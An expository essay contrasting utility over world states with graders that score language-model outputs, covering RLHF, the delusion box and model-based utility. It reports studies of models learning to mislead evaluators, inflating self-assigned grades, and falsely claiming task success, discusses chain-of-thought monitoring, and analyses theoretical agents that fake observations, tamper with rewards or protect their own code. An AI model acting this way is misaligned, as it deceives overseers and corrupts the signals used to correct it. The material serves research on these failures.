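# Rewards over model outputs and utilities over world states

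## What a utility function and a grader each take as input

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent that acts on one chooses the action with the highest expected number. Economists and decision theorists developed the idea to describe rational choice. Early writers on AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, borrowed it to describe the goal of an advanced machine. They often applied it to states of the world, such as whether a patient recovered or how much steel a mill produced.

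Developers use a different method to train language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents. A grader scores the model's outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a learned model, a test program or a person. It bases the score on text, a record of commands or a test result, so a fact that leaves no trace in that input cannot affect the score.

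Both things are functions that return a number, and people often discuss them in one vocabulary. They differ in what goes between the brackets.

### A pump in a cellar

Suppose a controller operates a pump in a cellar. A world state is a full description of how things are at a given time, whether or not anyone observes it. In this example, the state is just whether the cellar is dry or flooded. Each evening the controller takes one of three actions. It can leave the pump off, run the pump, or leave the pump off and winch the float sensor up from the floor. Each morning it receives an observation, which is the sensor's reading, "wet" or "dry". The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, so after a week it contains seven of each. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action, for instance "always run the pump after a wet reading, and otherwise run it half of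 the time".

Suppose the utility function U(s) is 1 for a dry cellar and 0 for a flooded one. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The cellar floods on 30% of rainy nights without the pump and 5% with it. Running the pump therefore has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, and the other two actions have 0.70 each, so the controller runs the pump.

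Now replace U with a function u(h) of the history that returns 1 when the morning reading is "dry". On the floor the sensor misses one flood in ten; up on the winch it always shows "dry". Leaving the pump off is worth 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.73, running it is worth 0.955, and lifting the sensor is worth 1. The rain and the pump are the same as before. Only the input of the function has changed, and the best action is now to blind the sensor. (A history contains the actions too, so a designer could write a u that returns 0 whenever the sensor has left the floor. Whether patches of that sort can ever be general enough is part of a long dispute over state-based and observation-based utility.)

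Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, has its own standard version of this picture. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set it out as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of the next state given the present state and action, and a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 for taking action a in state s. The value of a policy π from a starting state is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ:

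$$\text{value} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\,]$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second and so on, and E is the expected value when π picks the actions. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for every dry night, a controller that never lets the cellar flood gets a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Because the sum runs over time, an action that brings no reward tonight can still raise the total by improving later states. In this basic version the policy takes the state itself as input, so the reading cannot differ from the actual state of the cellar.

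Engineers also use the word "state" when they describe a language model as a decision process. The action is the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the state is the text so far. This state contains only text, even when the text describes a physical thing such as a cellar.

### Four types of objective

| Objective | What it takes as input | The question it answers about the cellar |
|---|---|---|
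| U(s) | A world state | Is the cellar dry? |
| u(h) | A history of actions and observations | What did the sensor show, and after which actions? |
| R(x, y) | A prompt x and a reply y | Is this good advice on keeping a cellar dry? |
| R(transcript, final files) | The record of an agent's run and the files it leaves behind | Do the record and the files show a working pump program? |

Suppose a householder asks a chatbot how to keep a cellar dry, and a grader of the third type scores the reply. The score depends only on the prompt and the reply, so it stays the same even if the cellar floods the next night or turns out never to have existed. Formally, R(x, y) is constant across all world states in which the same prompt x received the same reply y. Facts about cellars do affect the score, but only through information about damp that the people or data behind the grader had already supplied.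 For a given prompt, the model can raise its score only by writing a different reply.

That holds for a frozen grader, one that does not change while the model trains against it. It also assumes that writing a reply does nothing except produce text for the grader to read.

The fourth type, an agent's run, combines features of the first two. Suppose the householder asks a coding agent to repair the pump's control program. The agent issues commands, reads their output, edits files and stops. Its transcript is close to a history in the classical sense, since it contains actions and the observations they produced. The final files are a small piece of the world state, and the grader inspects them directly. The agent can therefore affect its score by changing its environment as well as by choosing words. If the agent can write to the test program or the log, it can also change the scoring process,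 which the literature calls reward tampering.

The two functions are also used at different times. In the classical picture, the agent uses its utility function to choose an action. It predicts what each action would lead to, computes the expected utilities and picks the action with the highest. A grader scores an output after the model has produced it, and the training algorithm uses the score to change the model's parameters. Scoring usually stops when training ends, and the model then answers users without computing R. It might still have learned to pursue high scores as a goal, but we can't tell from the type of R whether it has.

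### Training from human preferences

The best-known way to obtain an R(x, y) is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline. It begins with a model already trained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on replies written by people. Such replies are expensive and cover only part of what people prefer, so the later stages rely on judgments of replies that already exist.

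The developers first collect comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two replies and marks the better one. Each record in the dataset contains the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply.

Next they fit a reward model, a grader that learns to predict those choices. In practice it usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer on top, which turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. With prompt and reply written separately, it gives the probability that an annotator prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ as

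$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the reward model gives one reply about the cellar a score of 2.0 and another 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since σ(1.5) = 1 / (1 + 0.223) ≈ 0.82, the model predicts that annotators will choose the first reply about 82 times in 100. Fitting adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the log-probability of the choices annotators actually made. If the annotator chose the first reply, this record contributes a loss of −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If the annotator chose the second, the loss would be about 1.70, and fitting would push the first reply's score down relative to the second's, eventually below it.

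The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 82 percent. A reward of 2.0 therefore places a reply relative to other replies to the same prompt, and does not measure an amount of anything in the world, such as litres of water kept out.

Finally the developers optimize the policy, which at this point is the language model itself, seen as a rule π that gives a probability to each reply. The model writes replies to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability toward the replies that scored well. Miao and colleagues use proximal policy optimization, which they call the industry standard. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In its common form the quantity to maximize is the average, over prompts and sampled replies, of

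$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where β sets how much drift costs. If training has made a certain reply 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with β = 0.1 the reply loses 0.3 from its reward. Averaged over replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, hence the name "KL penalty".

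In this standard setup, the maximization changes only the policy, so the reward model acting as grader stays fixed. The penalty, like the reward, depends only on the prompt and the reply.

The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the annotators. According to Miao and colleagues, optimization tends to improve the replies at first, but later leads the policy to produce padded or overcautious text that the reward model wrongly scores well. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. These cases are a form of it called reward gaming, in which the output exploits a flaw in the scoring rule without tampering with the scoring process.

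Training can teach a model to mislead people even when the training reward takes the same inputs as the reward developers want. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: the one developers want, the one hurried human evaluators give, and the automatic one used in training. Each maps an input and an output to a number. On a reading task, the model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After training against a reward model built from public preference votes, evaluators approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, while its accuracy barely changed. Where the model was wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. The models were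 small even for 2024, at about seven billion parameters, and the exact figures may not carry over to current ones. The failure arose because the training reward differed from the intended one on the same prompts and replies, and it required no access to the grader or to anything beyond the text.

### Other graders, and what each one reads

Reward models trained on comparisons are one of several kinds of grader now in use. For code, developers often use unit tests, small programs that run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. The tests take only the code's behavior as input, so its readability doesn't affect the score. In the programming half of their experiment, Wen and colleagues gave the model a reward of 1 for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of about 34 on average. They had noticed that human evaluators, on their own, also wrote only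 two or three simple tests per program. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests. After training, the model wrote more programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but still contained errors, and its programs became harder to read.

Language models also serve as judges. The developer writes a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the risk of running a pump dry", and the judge takes the rubric and the output as input and returns a score. For an agent, the output may be a long transcript. A judge can score jobs that no test covers, but it can also score a confident account of the work as if it were the work itself. In self-grading, the judge is the model in training or a copy of it. A copy saved at the start of training is a frozen grader. If the current version does the grading, the grader changes with every update, so the RLHF formula's separation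 between the parameters being trained and the grader's fixed parameters no longer holds.

For each of these, someone has to decide which parts of a run the grader receives. The clearest case is the chain of thought z, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. A developer can build a grader R(x, z, y) that receives the reasoning or a grader R(x, y) that does not, and the model's run looks the same either way.

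The argument for leaving z out of the grader's input is that this keeps z useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag suspicious behaviour. The reasoning may contain things that training penalizes in outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. These monitors don't set rewards. If the grader also reads the reasoning, training can teach the model to leave out the incriminating parts. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that, for this reason, the company has had a policy against grading chains of thought directly.

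The same post disclosed that the policy had failed in places. A new detection system found that graders had received the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects too small to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely agreed. It put the affected share at 1.5 percent of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and noted that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8 percent of training episodes for three of its models. It also noted that the published evidence would not reveal a model that mentions a dangerous goal in one run in a thousand, loses reward only in those runs, and learns to stop mentioning it.

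In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for reinforcement-learning runs. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is a recommendation, and the earlier accident is a reason not to assume that every run follows it. Removing z from the grader's input also doesn't shield z completely. Redwood Research notes that training on outputs alone has sometimes changed the reasoning too, which is unsurprising when the same parameters produce both.

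The classical warnings about advanced agents mostly started from U(s) or u(h). They describe an agent that feeds itself false observations, seizes its own reward signal, or finds that its goal refers to things its improved picture of the world no longer contains. It is unclear which of these arguments depend on the type of the objective. Some may need only a strong optimizer and a faulty score, in which case they apply to a frozen reward model as much as to the cellar controller. Others may need a score that depends on something the agent can alter, which is sometimes true of a coding agent's run but not of a single reply to a frozen grader.

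## Utility over states, over observations and over beliefs

In the most mathematical part of the early literature, agents had utilities over histories. Researchers often proposed utility over world states as a fix for the problems this caused. This work therefore doesn't fit the common description of early agents as having utilities over world states, in contrast to today's graders, which score text.

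### AIXI and the agents modelled on it

The best-known of these agents is AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) proposes it as a possible mathematical definition of AI, though no computer could run it exactly. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action, and the environment then returns an input with two parts, an ordinary observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. If the last cycle is m, the agent's utility from cycle k onwards is rₖ + … + rₘ. Because the environment is unknown, AIXI considers every computable one, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can produce, and picks the action with the highest expected sum of rewards.

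"The state space is the space of complete histories," Hutter writes. AIXI receives its reward through the same channel as everything else it observes, and the definition leaves open which facts about the world, if any, the reward reflects. Hutter did this because people would eventually play the part of the environment and would want to set the agent's standard of good and bad. A person who hands out these rewards resembles a grader, except that AIXI receives the number as an input and plans to get more of it. When a language model is trained, its score usually goes to the training algorithm and not to the model.

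*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines utility as a function u: H → [0, 1], where H is the set of possible histories, and compares four agents. The reward-seeker's utility is its latest reward. The goal-seeker's is 1 at the moment its observations meet the goal and 0 otherwise. The prediction-seeker's is 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, and the knowledge-seeker's rises with the number of candidate environments its history has ruled out. None of these utility functions takes a world state as input. Those of the reward-seeker and the goal-seeker, the two that most resemble agents given a task, depend on observations alone, and Ring and Orseau argue that both agents would feed themselves false observations if they could.

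In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain that by an advanced AI's goals they mean a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs", not the goals of a reinforcement learner, which might seize its own reward. They cite Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) and Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) for this, but neither paper quite defines utility over states. Dewey's utility functions take histories as input, and Hibbard's take the agent's own model of the world.

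Theorists still use history-based utility. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the history, and lists Hibbard's proposal among the earlier suggestions that its framework covers. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of history and then stop, and one interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. The utility function must then assign a value to a history that breaks off. In one example, an agent can take a safe reward of 1 every turn, or a reward of 2 with an even chance each time that everything ends before the reward arrives. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive turns, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. Summing rewards this way counts everything after the end as zero, and a designer who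 is free to choose another utility function must decide whether that is right.

### Three inputs for a utility function

Observation utility is a function of the history. In AIXI, the agent adds up rewards that arrive from outside. Dewey's "observation-utility maximizers" instead apply their own utility function to what they have observed. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses his term for optimizing any history-based reward function. An agent that computes its own utility gains nothing by taking control of a reward channel, but its observations still arrive through a channel it could tamper with. Dewey also allowed for a designer who can't settle on one function. As Hibbard describes it, the agent holds a pool of candidate utility functions, and what it observes changes the probability of each.

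A history contains actions, so a function of this type could depend on them, but the utility function of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker depends only on observations. In the diamond example below, "observation utility" means this narrower form.

State utility is the U(s) of the cellar example. For an agent with history h, the expected utility of an action a is

$$\sum_s P(s \mid h, a)\, U(s)$$

where P(s | h, a) is the probability of state s if the agent takes action a after history h. The agent needs beliefs to compute this sum, but U itself applies to how things really turn out. If the beliefs are wrong, the agent can expect a high utility and end up with a low one.

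Model-based utility, which others call belief-based, applies the designer's function to the agent's picture of the world. Hibbard's version has two steps. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q \; P(h \mid q)\, \rho(q)$$

Here P(h | q) is the probability that model q gives to the observations in h, and ρ(q) is a prior weight that favours short models. A model that gave three successive observations probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 has P(h | q) = 0.128. The agent then scores the internal states z of the winning model, each weighted by its probability given the history:

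$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q^*)\, u_{q^*}(h, z)$$

Everything on the right-hand side comes from h, so model-based utility is a function of the history. The designer of the cellar controller could have patched u(h) by hand to return 0 whenever the float sensor had left the floor. Hibbard's construction is a general method for making such patches. If the model includes the effect of the winch, a "dry" reading from a raised sensor doesn't count as evidence that the cellar is dry, and nobody has to list the winch in advance.

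Hibbard took the idea from human motivation. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), gives the example of films. Watching a film changes the viewer's picture of a make-believe world but not their picture of the real world, even though both pictures come from observation.

### A diamond and a photograph

Suppose a robot has to get a diamond into a vault, and a camera in the vault supplies its observations. It can carry the diamond there, which succeeds with probability 0.7. Or it can leave the diamond outside and hang a photograph of one in front of the lens, which always makes the camera show a diamond.

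State utility is 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't. Carrying the diamond has an expected utility of 0.7 and using the photograph has an expected utility of 0, so the robot carries the diamond.

Observation utility is 1 if the camera shows a diamond. Carrying the diamond still has an expected utility of 0.7, because the camera shows a diamond exactly when the robot succeeds. Hanging the photograph has an expected utility of 1, so the robot does that instead.

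Belief-based utility is the probability that the robot's model gives to the diamond being in the vault. After the robot tries to carry the diamond there, the image shows whether it is in the vault, so the probability is 1 in seven cases out of ten and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.7. After the robot hangs the photograph, the camera also shows a diamond. But the history includes hanging the photograph, and given that action, the model predicts the same image whether the vault is full or empty. The robot knows that it left the diamond outside, so hanging the photograph has a utility of 0.

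Suppose the score comes from a grader that reads only the robot's written report and gives 1 to any clear statement that the diamond is in the vault. The robot can write such a statement after carrying the diamond, after hanging the photograph or after standing still all day. It scores 1 in each case, so hanging the photograph adds nothing to the score.

| Objective | Carry the diamond | Hang the photograph | Do nothing |
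|---|---|---|---|
| State utility | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Observation utility | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Belief-based utility | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Score on a favourable report | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The report grader scores one of the robot's own actions, so it fits none of the three positions. A report is not a state of the vault, and it isn't an observation because it goes from the robot to the world, not from the world to the robot. It may express a belief, but the grader has no access to the belief and scores the sentence the same with or without one. (One could call this a history utility that ignores every observation, but none of the writers above proposed one.) To fool a camera, the robot has to do something physical in the vault, within the limits of its skill and the room's layout, whereas a false report is as easy to write as a true one.

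State utility and belief-based utility agree in the table because the robot's beliefs are correct. Suppose a thief hangs the photograph in a tenth of the cases where the robot fails. The camera then shows a diamond with probability 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73. A robot whose model includes the thief assigns a probability of 0.70/0.73 ≈ 0.96 to the diamond being there when the camera shows one, so its expected utility is 0.73 × 0.96 ≈ 0.70, the same as under state utility. A robot whose model leaves out the thief computes 0.73, because it also counts the 0.03 probability of an empty vault with a photograph as success.

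### Why a model-based agent would keep its sensors working

Hibbard worked through two toy environments with a simple version of the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. In the easier one, a bit keeps its value for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent earns 1 whenever its guess from the previous step matches the bit. If it leaves its observations alone, it can predict the bit on three steps out of four and must guess on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps overwriting them, it must guess on every step and averages 0.5.

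In the other environment, the agent never observes the bit that its utility depends on and has to infer it from two others. The environment cycles through seven configurations, and a random flip disturbs the cycle on one step in a hundred. The agent again does better with accurate readings, because each flip makes its old information less useful.

The robot leaves its sensors alone because its record of its own actions makes the photograph worthless, whereas the guessing agents do so because they need fresh information to gain more utility later. Hibbard notes that this second reason can disappear. Once an agent has an accurate model of a deterministic environment, it can predict everything without looking, and its utility function no longer gives it a reason to keep observing. The examples therefore do not establish a general immunity to false observations.

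Hibbard proves that an agent able to rewrite its own code would not adopt observation utility and then hang the photograph, provided that it judges a rewrite by its present utility function, discounts the future at a constant rate and changes itself only for a strict gain. The robot's present function assigns 0 to a future of hanging photographs and 0.7 to a future of carrying diamonds. The proof also applies to other kinds of utility function, so an agent that started with observation utility would keep valuing its photographs. It further assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, which is a strong assumption about software on an ordinary computer.

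### What each position costs

State utility would be the obvious choice if designers could always compute it, and Hibbard says that ideally an agent's utility would come from the actual state of its environment. This works in chess because the program has access to the whole board and the designer can define U over positions. For the vault, the designer first needs an ontology, a set of objects and properties in which to define "diamond" and "in the vault". If the agent later replaces that ontology with a better one, the definition may lose its meaning. The designer also needs access to the facts that doesn't depend on a camera, a witness or another fallible source. Nobody has such access to the world at large, although a program that inspects an agent's final files has it for those files.

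Belief-based utility needs no such access, but the designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned anything, so the designer's words must later be linked to the agent's model. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", which an algorithm later matches to some structure in the learned model. The specification may match nothing or several things. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and doesn't say how it would work. That algorithm would have to solve much of the original problem of telling a machine what one wants.

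The function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, as Everitt and colleagues point out, or the agent can score well by holding beliefs that the function misinterprets. The beliefs must be true as well. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Hibbard calls such failures serious and much simpler than wireheading, which here means an agent manipulating its own reward or observations. In addition, no known algorithm finds the best model q* in general, so any real agent would have to score the states of a model that is merely good.

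A utility function over observations rewards how the world appears to the agent. A designer can compute it from data that actually exist, which probably explains much of why it is still used. But Hibbard remarks that a designer who knows nothing about the environment couldn't write a good function of observations either. For example, someone who doesn't know where the vault camera points has no reason to reward one image over another.

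### When observations can stand in for states

A score on observations can reproduce a score on states if and only if any two states that the agent can bring about, and that produce the same observation, have the same utility. The designer can then define g(o) as the utility shared by the states that produce o. Those states may still differ in ways that don't affect utility. For example, a full vault may look the same on camera by day and by night, which does no harm if the utility doesn't depend on the hour.

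If a full vault and an empty one produce the same image, the condition fails and no choice of g can fix it. The function g assigns the image a single number, but the full vault should get 1 and the empty one 0, so the number is off by at least a half for one of them. The condition covers only states "that the agent can bring about", so the camera is a perfect measure of success as long as the robot can't get a photograph of the full vault to put in front of it. If the robot finds a printer, it can make such a photograph, and the camera is no longer a perfect measure.

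For this reason, the image's accuracy under one policy is little evidence of its accuracy under another. Suppose the designers watch a thousand honest attempts to carry the diamond and find that the image was right every time. Under the policy of hanging photographs, the image is wrong every time, and an optimizer moves toward that policy because it scores higher.

A designer only needs both scores to favour the same action, not to agree exactly. If the photograph fooled the camera only 60 percent of the time, hanging it would be worth 0.6 under observation utility, so the robot would carry the diamond, which is worth 0.7. But this depends on the robot being bad at hanging photographs. If its success rate rose above 70 percent, hanging the photograph would become the best action under observation utility, even with the same camera and scoring rule.

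States that look alike at one moment may have different histories. A function of the robot's whole history of actions and observations can distinguish a real diamond from a photograph the robot hung, because the history includes the act of hanging it. If a thief hung the photograph, the robot's actions and observations may be the same as with a real diamond. Any function of the history then returns the same number in both cases, including belief-based utility, which can only divide probability between them. Better reasoning won't distinguish the two cases, but another observation might, such as the reading of a scale under the spot where the diamond should lie, though the thief could then add a stone of the right weight.

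The grader that reads only the report cannot distinguish two vaults if the robot writes the same sentence about both. Its score can track whether the diamond is in the vault only if the robot describes the two cases differently, and whether it does depends on the policy that the grader is being used to train.

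## The delusion box and where it could sit when text is scored

In most early theory of intelligent agents, the agent stood outside its environment and could not interfere with its observations. Ring and Orseau considered this unrealistic, because a real-world agent can usually alter its immediate surroundings, including its sensors. They added this ability to their mathematical model as the delusion box and asked which agents would use it.

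Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, although they give proofs where they can. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard builds on the arguments but notes that they are not complete proofs. Each argument also depends on assumptions that may not hold for a grader of text.

### How the box works

The environment has two parts. The inner environment contains whatever the designers care about, such as the vault and the diamond. The box sits between the inner environment and the agent. At step t the inner environment sends out an observation oᵉₜ, and the box turns it into the observation oₜ that the agent receives:

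$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t), \qquad a_t = (d_t, a^e_t)$$

As the second equation shows, each action consists of dₜ, a program that the box runs, and aᵉₜ, the ordinary action that affects the inner environment. At the start, d is the identity function, which passes on every observation unchanged. The agent can replace it with a program that adds a diamond to each image, or with one that ignores its input and always returns the same image. The inner environment does not receive this program as input, so changing the program does not affect the diamond in that environment.

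The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts or that there is a box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be as confident of both facts as each argument requires.

### Four agents with access to a box

The reward-seeker receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum, and leave the rest of the observations unchanged.

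Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box is there and at worst 0 when it isn't, so its expected reward per step is at least p. If it doesn't try, it gets r when the box is there and at best 1 when it isn't, so its expected reward is at most pr + (1 − p). Using the box is therefore certain to be better when

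$$p > pr + (1 - p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

For r = 0.5 the threshold is 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67, and for r = 0.9 it is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. An agent that already earns a high reward honestly has less to gain from the box, so it needs to be more confident that the box exists.

These figures are upper limits because the derivation assumes that honest work earns a perfect reward in a world without a box and that a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing. If honest work earned r in both worlds, the agent would switch as soon as p exceeded r (0.5 or 0.9). Hibbard's model-based utility would remove the incentive to use the box, because the agent would know that it had programmed the reward itself.

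For the goal-seeker, the value of meeting the goal halves with each step of delay. Suppose the box could show a diamond in the vault after one step, while carrying a diamond there takes five. Using the box is worth at least p/2 and carrying the diamond at most 1/32, so the agent uses the box if p exceeds 1/16. The argument works only if the false observation arrives sooner than the real one. If both took five steps, p would have to exceed 1, so the argument would give the agent no reason to use the box.

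The prediction-seeker begins with many candidate environments, and each mistake it makes rules out at least half of the remaining probability. It therefore needs about n mistakes to identify an environment with a prior probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. Suppose the environments containing a box have a total prior of 1/8 and the true environment has a prior of 1 in 2²⁰. The agent then needs about three mistakes to conclude that there is a box, but about twenty to learn how the world works. Once it believes in the box, it can program the box to output a stream of zeros and predict every one.

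The knowledge-seeker's goal is to rule out as many candidate environments as possible by some distant step. With the same numbers, using the box can't reduce the remaining probability below 1/8, because every environment with a box would return the observations that the agent programmed. Observing the inner environment can reduce that probability towards 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so the agent has a reason not to alter its observations.

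This argument is about an optimal knowledge-seeker that already knows the true environment when it chooses actions. Ring and Orseau only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also claim only that the agent won't use the box "consistently", so the agent might still use it occasionally.

According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a knowledge-seeker may prefer real observations if the box can't generate random ones. A source of noise could weaken that preference. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes agents that seek unpredictable observations from those that seek information about which environment they are in. The two coincide when every candidate environment is deterministic, but noise distracts the first kind.

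*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of these agents, includes a grid where a tile next to the starting position emits random observations. Two agents that seek unpredictability stopped exploring and watched the tile. A third agent, which valued only changes in its beliefs about the environment, explored normally. A delusion box with a random number generator would presumably attract the first two agents as well.

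Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general AI. Hibbard objects that a knowledge-seeker's utility function is very specialized, whereas people will want agents for many purposes. For example, a knowledge-seeker has no reason to keep a cellar dry once it understands how the cellar floods.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far nothing can happen to an agent's program while the agent feeds itself false observations. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and change that program. The agent's code is now part of the inner environment, although an imaginary computer of unlimited speed runs it from outside. Each action also has a third part, the program the agent proposes for its next step.

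For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its original program is unchanged and 0 otherwise. They argue that an optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box would behave exactly like this agent, but only under special conditions.

The reward-seeker's program can change only into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to return a reward of 0. The reward-seeker can also fake its reward while still receiving true information about the inner environment, so it can see threats coming. The agent already knows its environment.

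Under these conditions, an intact reward-seeker always gets 1 because it programs the box to return 1, and a simpleton always gets 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility function. The reward-seeker and the survival agent also give future steps the same weights, so they choose the same actions regardless of the task the designers meant to reward.

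Ring and Orseau think the result has a more general meaning and that a learning agent should approach the same behavior, but the special case doesn't establish this. If the environment could replace the reward-seeker with a different program that also set the box to 1, the reward would stay at its maximum. The agent would then have no reason to protect its original code, and the equivalence would fail.

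They also show that a survival agent may stop exploring. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. After enough deletions, the agent never takes action 0 again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless. The same kind of proof had already been applied to AIXI. This makes the earlier assumption about exploration harder to rely on, since an agent that avoids a risky action might never discover a box that the action would reveal.

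The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have a harder choice because using the box replaces their real observations, including any signs of danger, with false ones. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. It might also pursue the goal without the box if that were safe enough. The knowledge-seeker has to protect its program too, but it must also keep learning to gain utility.

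### Looking for a box in a training setup

A delusion box can raise a score only if the score depends on a signal from the world and the agent can alter that signal before it reaches the grader. Whether a training setup meets these conditions depends on what the grader takes as input.

A frozen grader that reads a single reply about keeping a cellar dry does not observe the cellar, so a program d would have no observation of it to alter. In the reward-seeker's inequality, p is 0, and the threshold 1/(2 − r) is at least one half.

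Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, point out that standard models of reinforcement learning assume secure access to feedback, meaning that the agent's actions cannot corrupt the process that produces its reward. They think this assumption may be unrealistic for agents that act in the same world as that process. Scoring single replies with a frozen grader comes close to satisfying it, provided that the reply does nothing except supply text. The model can still game the reward in this setup, but it doesn't need a delusion box to do so.

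In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had models write an answer followed by a grade for it between 0 and 1. In one condition, that grade was the reward. This small change to the setup created a channel through which the model could choose its reward directly, much like a reward-seeker that knows it has a delusion box.

Africa and Ting prove that inflating the grade is the best policy if it always earns 1 and honest actions earn at most some amount r below 1. Always inflating earns the maximum at every step, so a single honest step loses at least 1 − r, and no later step can make up the loss. Ring and Orseau's inequality gives the same result for p = 1, because 1/(2 − r) < 1 whenever r < 1.

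The experiments tested two models of seven to eight billion parameters on three tasks. When the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote one-sentence news summaries and graded them itself, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the summaries' measured quality stayed near 0.05. In a control condition where an external measure of quality set the reward, both figures were about 0.20.

In another condition the model still wrote a grade, but the grade didn't affect its reward. On summaries, grades still exceeded quality by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so the link to reward accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation. The effect also varied by task. On arithmetic, Mistral-7B inflated its grades but still reached an accuracy of 0.75.

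Ring and Orseau's agent has to believe the box exists before it plans to use it, but a model in training needs no such belief. It only has to write high grades often enough for training on the resulting reward to make them more likely.

### When the grader reads claims

Suppose a coding agent is asked to repair the pump's control program, and a grader reads only the agent's final report. Like the robot reporting on the diamond, the agent can score well by claiming success whether or not the repair worked. This resembles a delusion box program that ignores its input.

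A delusion box differs from a report in that it passes on accurate observations until the agent interferes. A report has no accurate default because the agent writes it. If the designer treats the report as a sensor reading, a false one is input tampering, which breaks the intended relation between the facts and what the grader sees. The same false report is reward gaming if the designer treats it as the product to be scored.

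*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines such reports in a customer-service benchmark that checks the final state of a database. Across eight model families, 1,730 runs failed, and in 616 of them the agent ended by claiming success. For example, an agent might say it had processed a refund when the database showed none.

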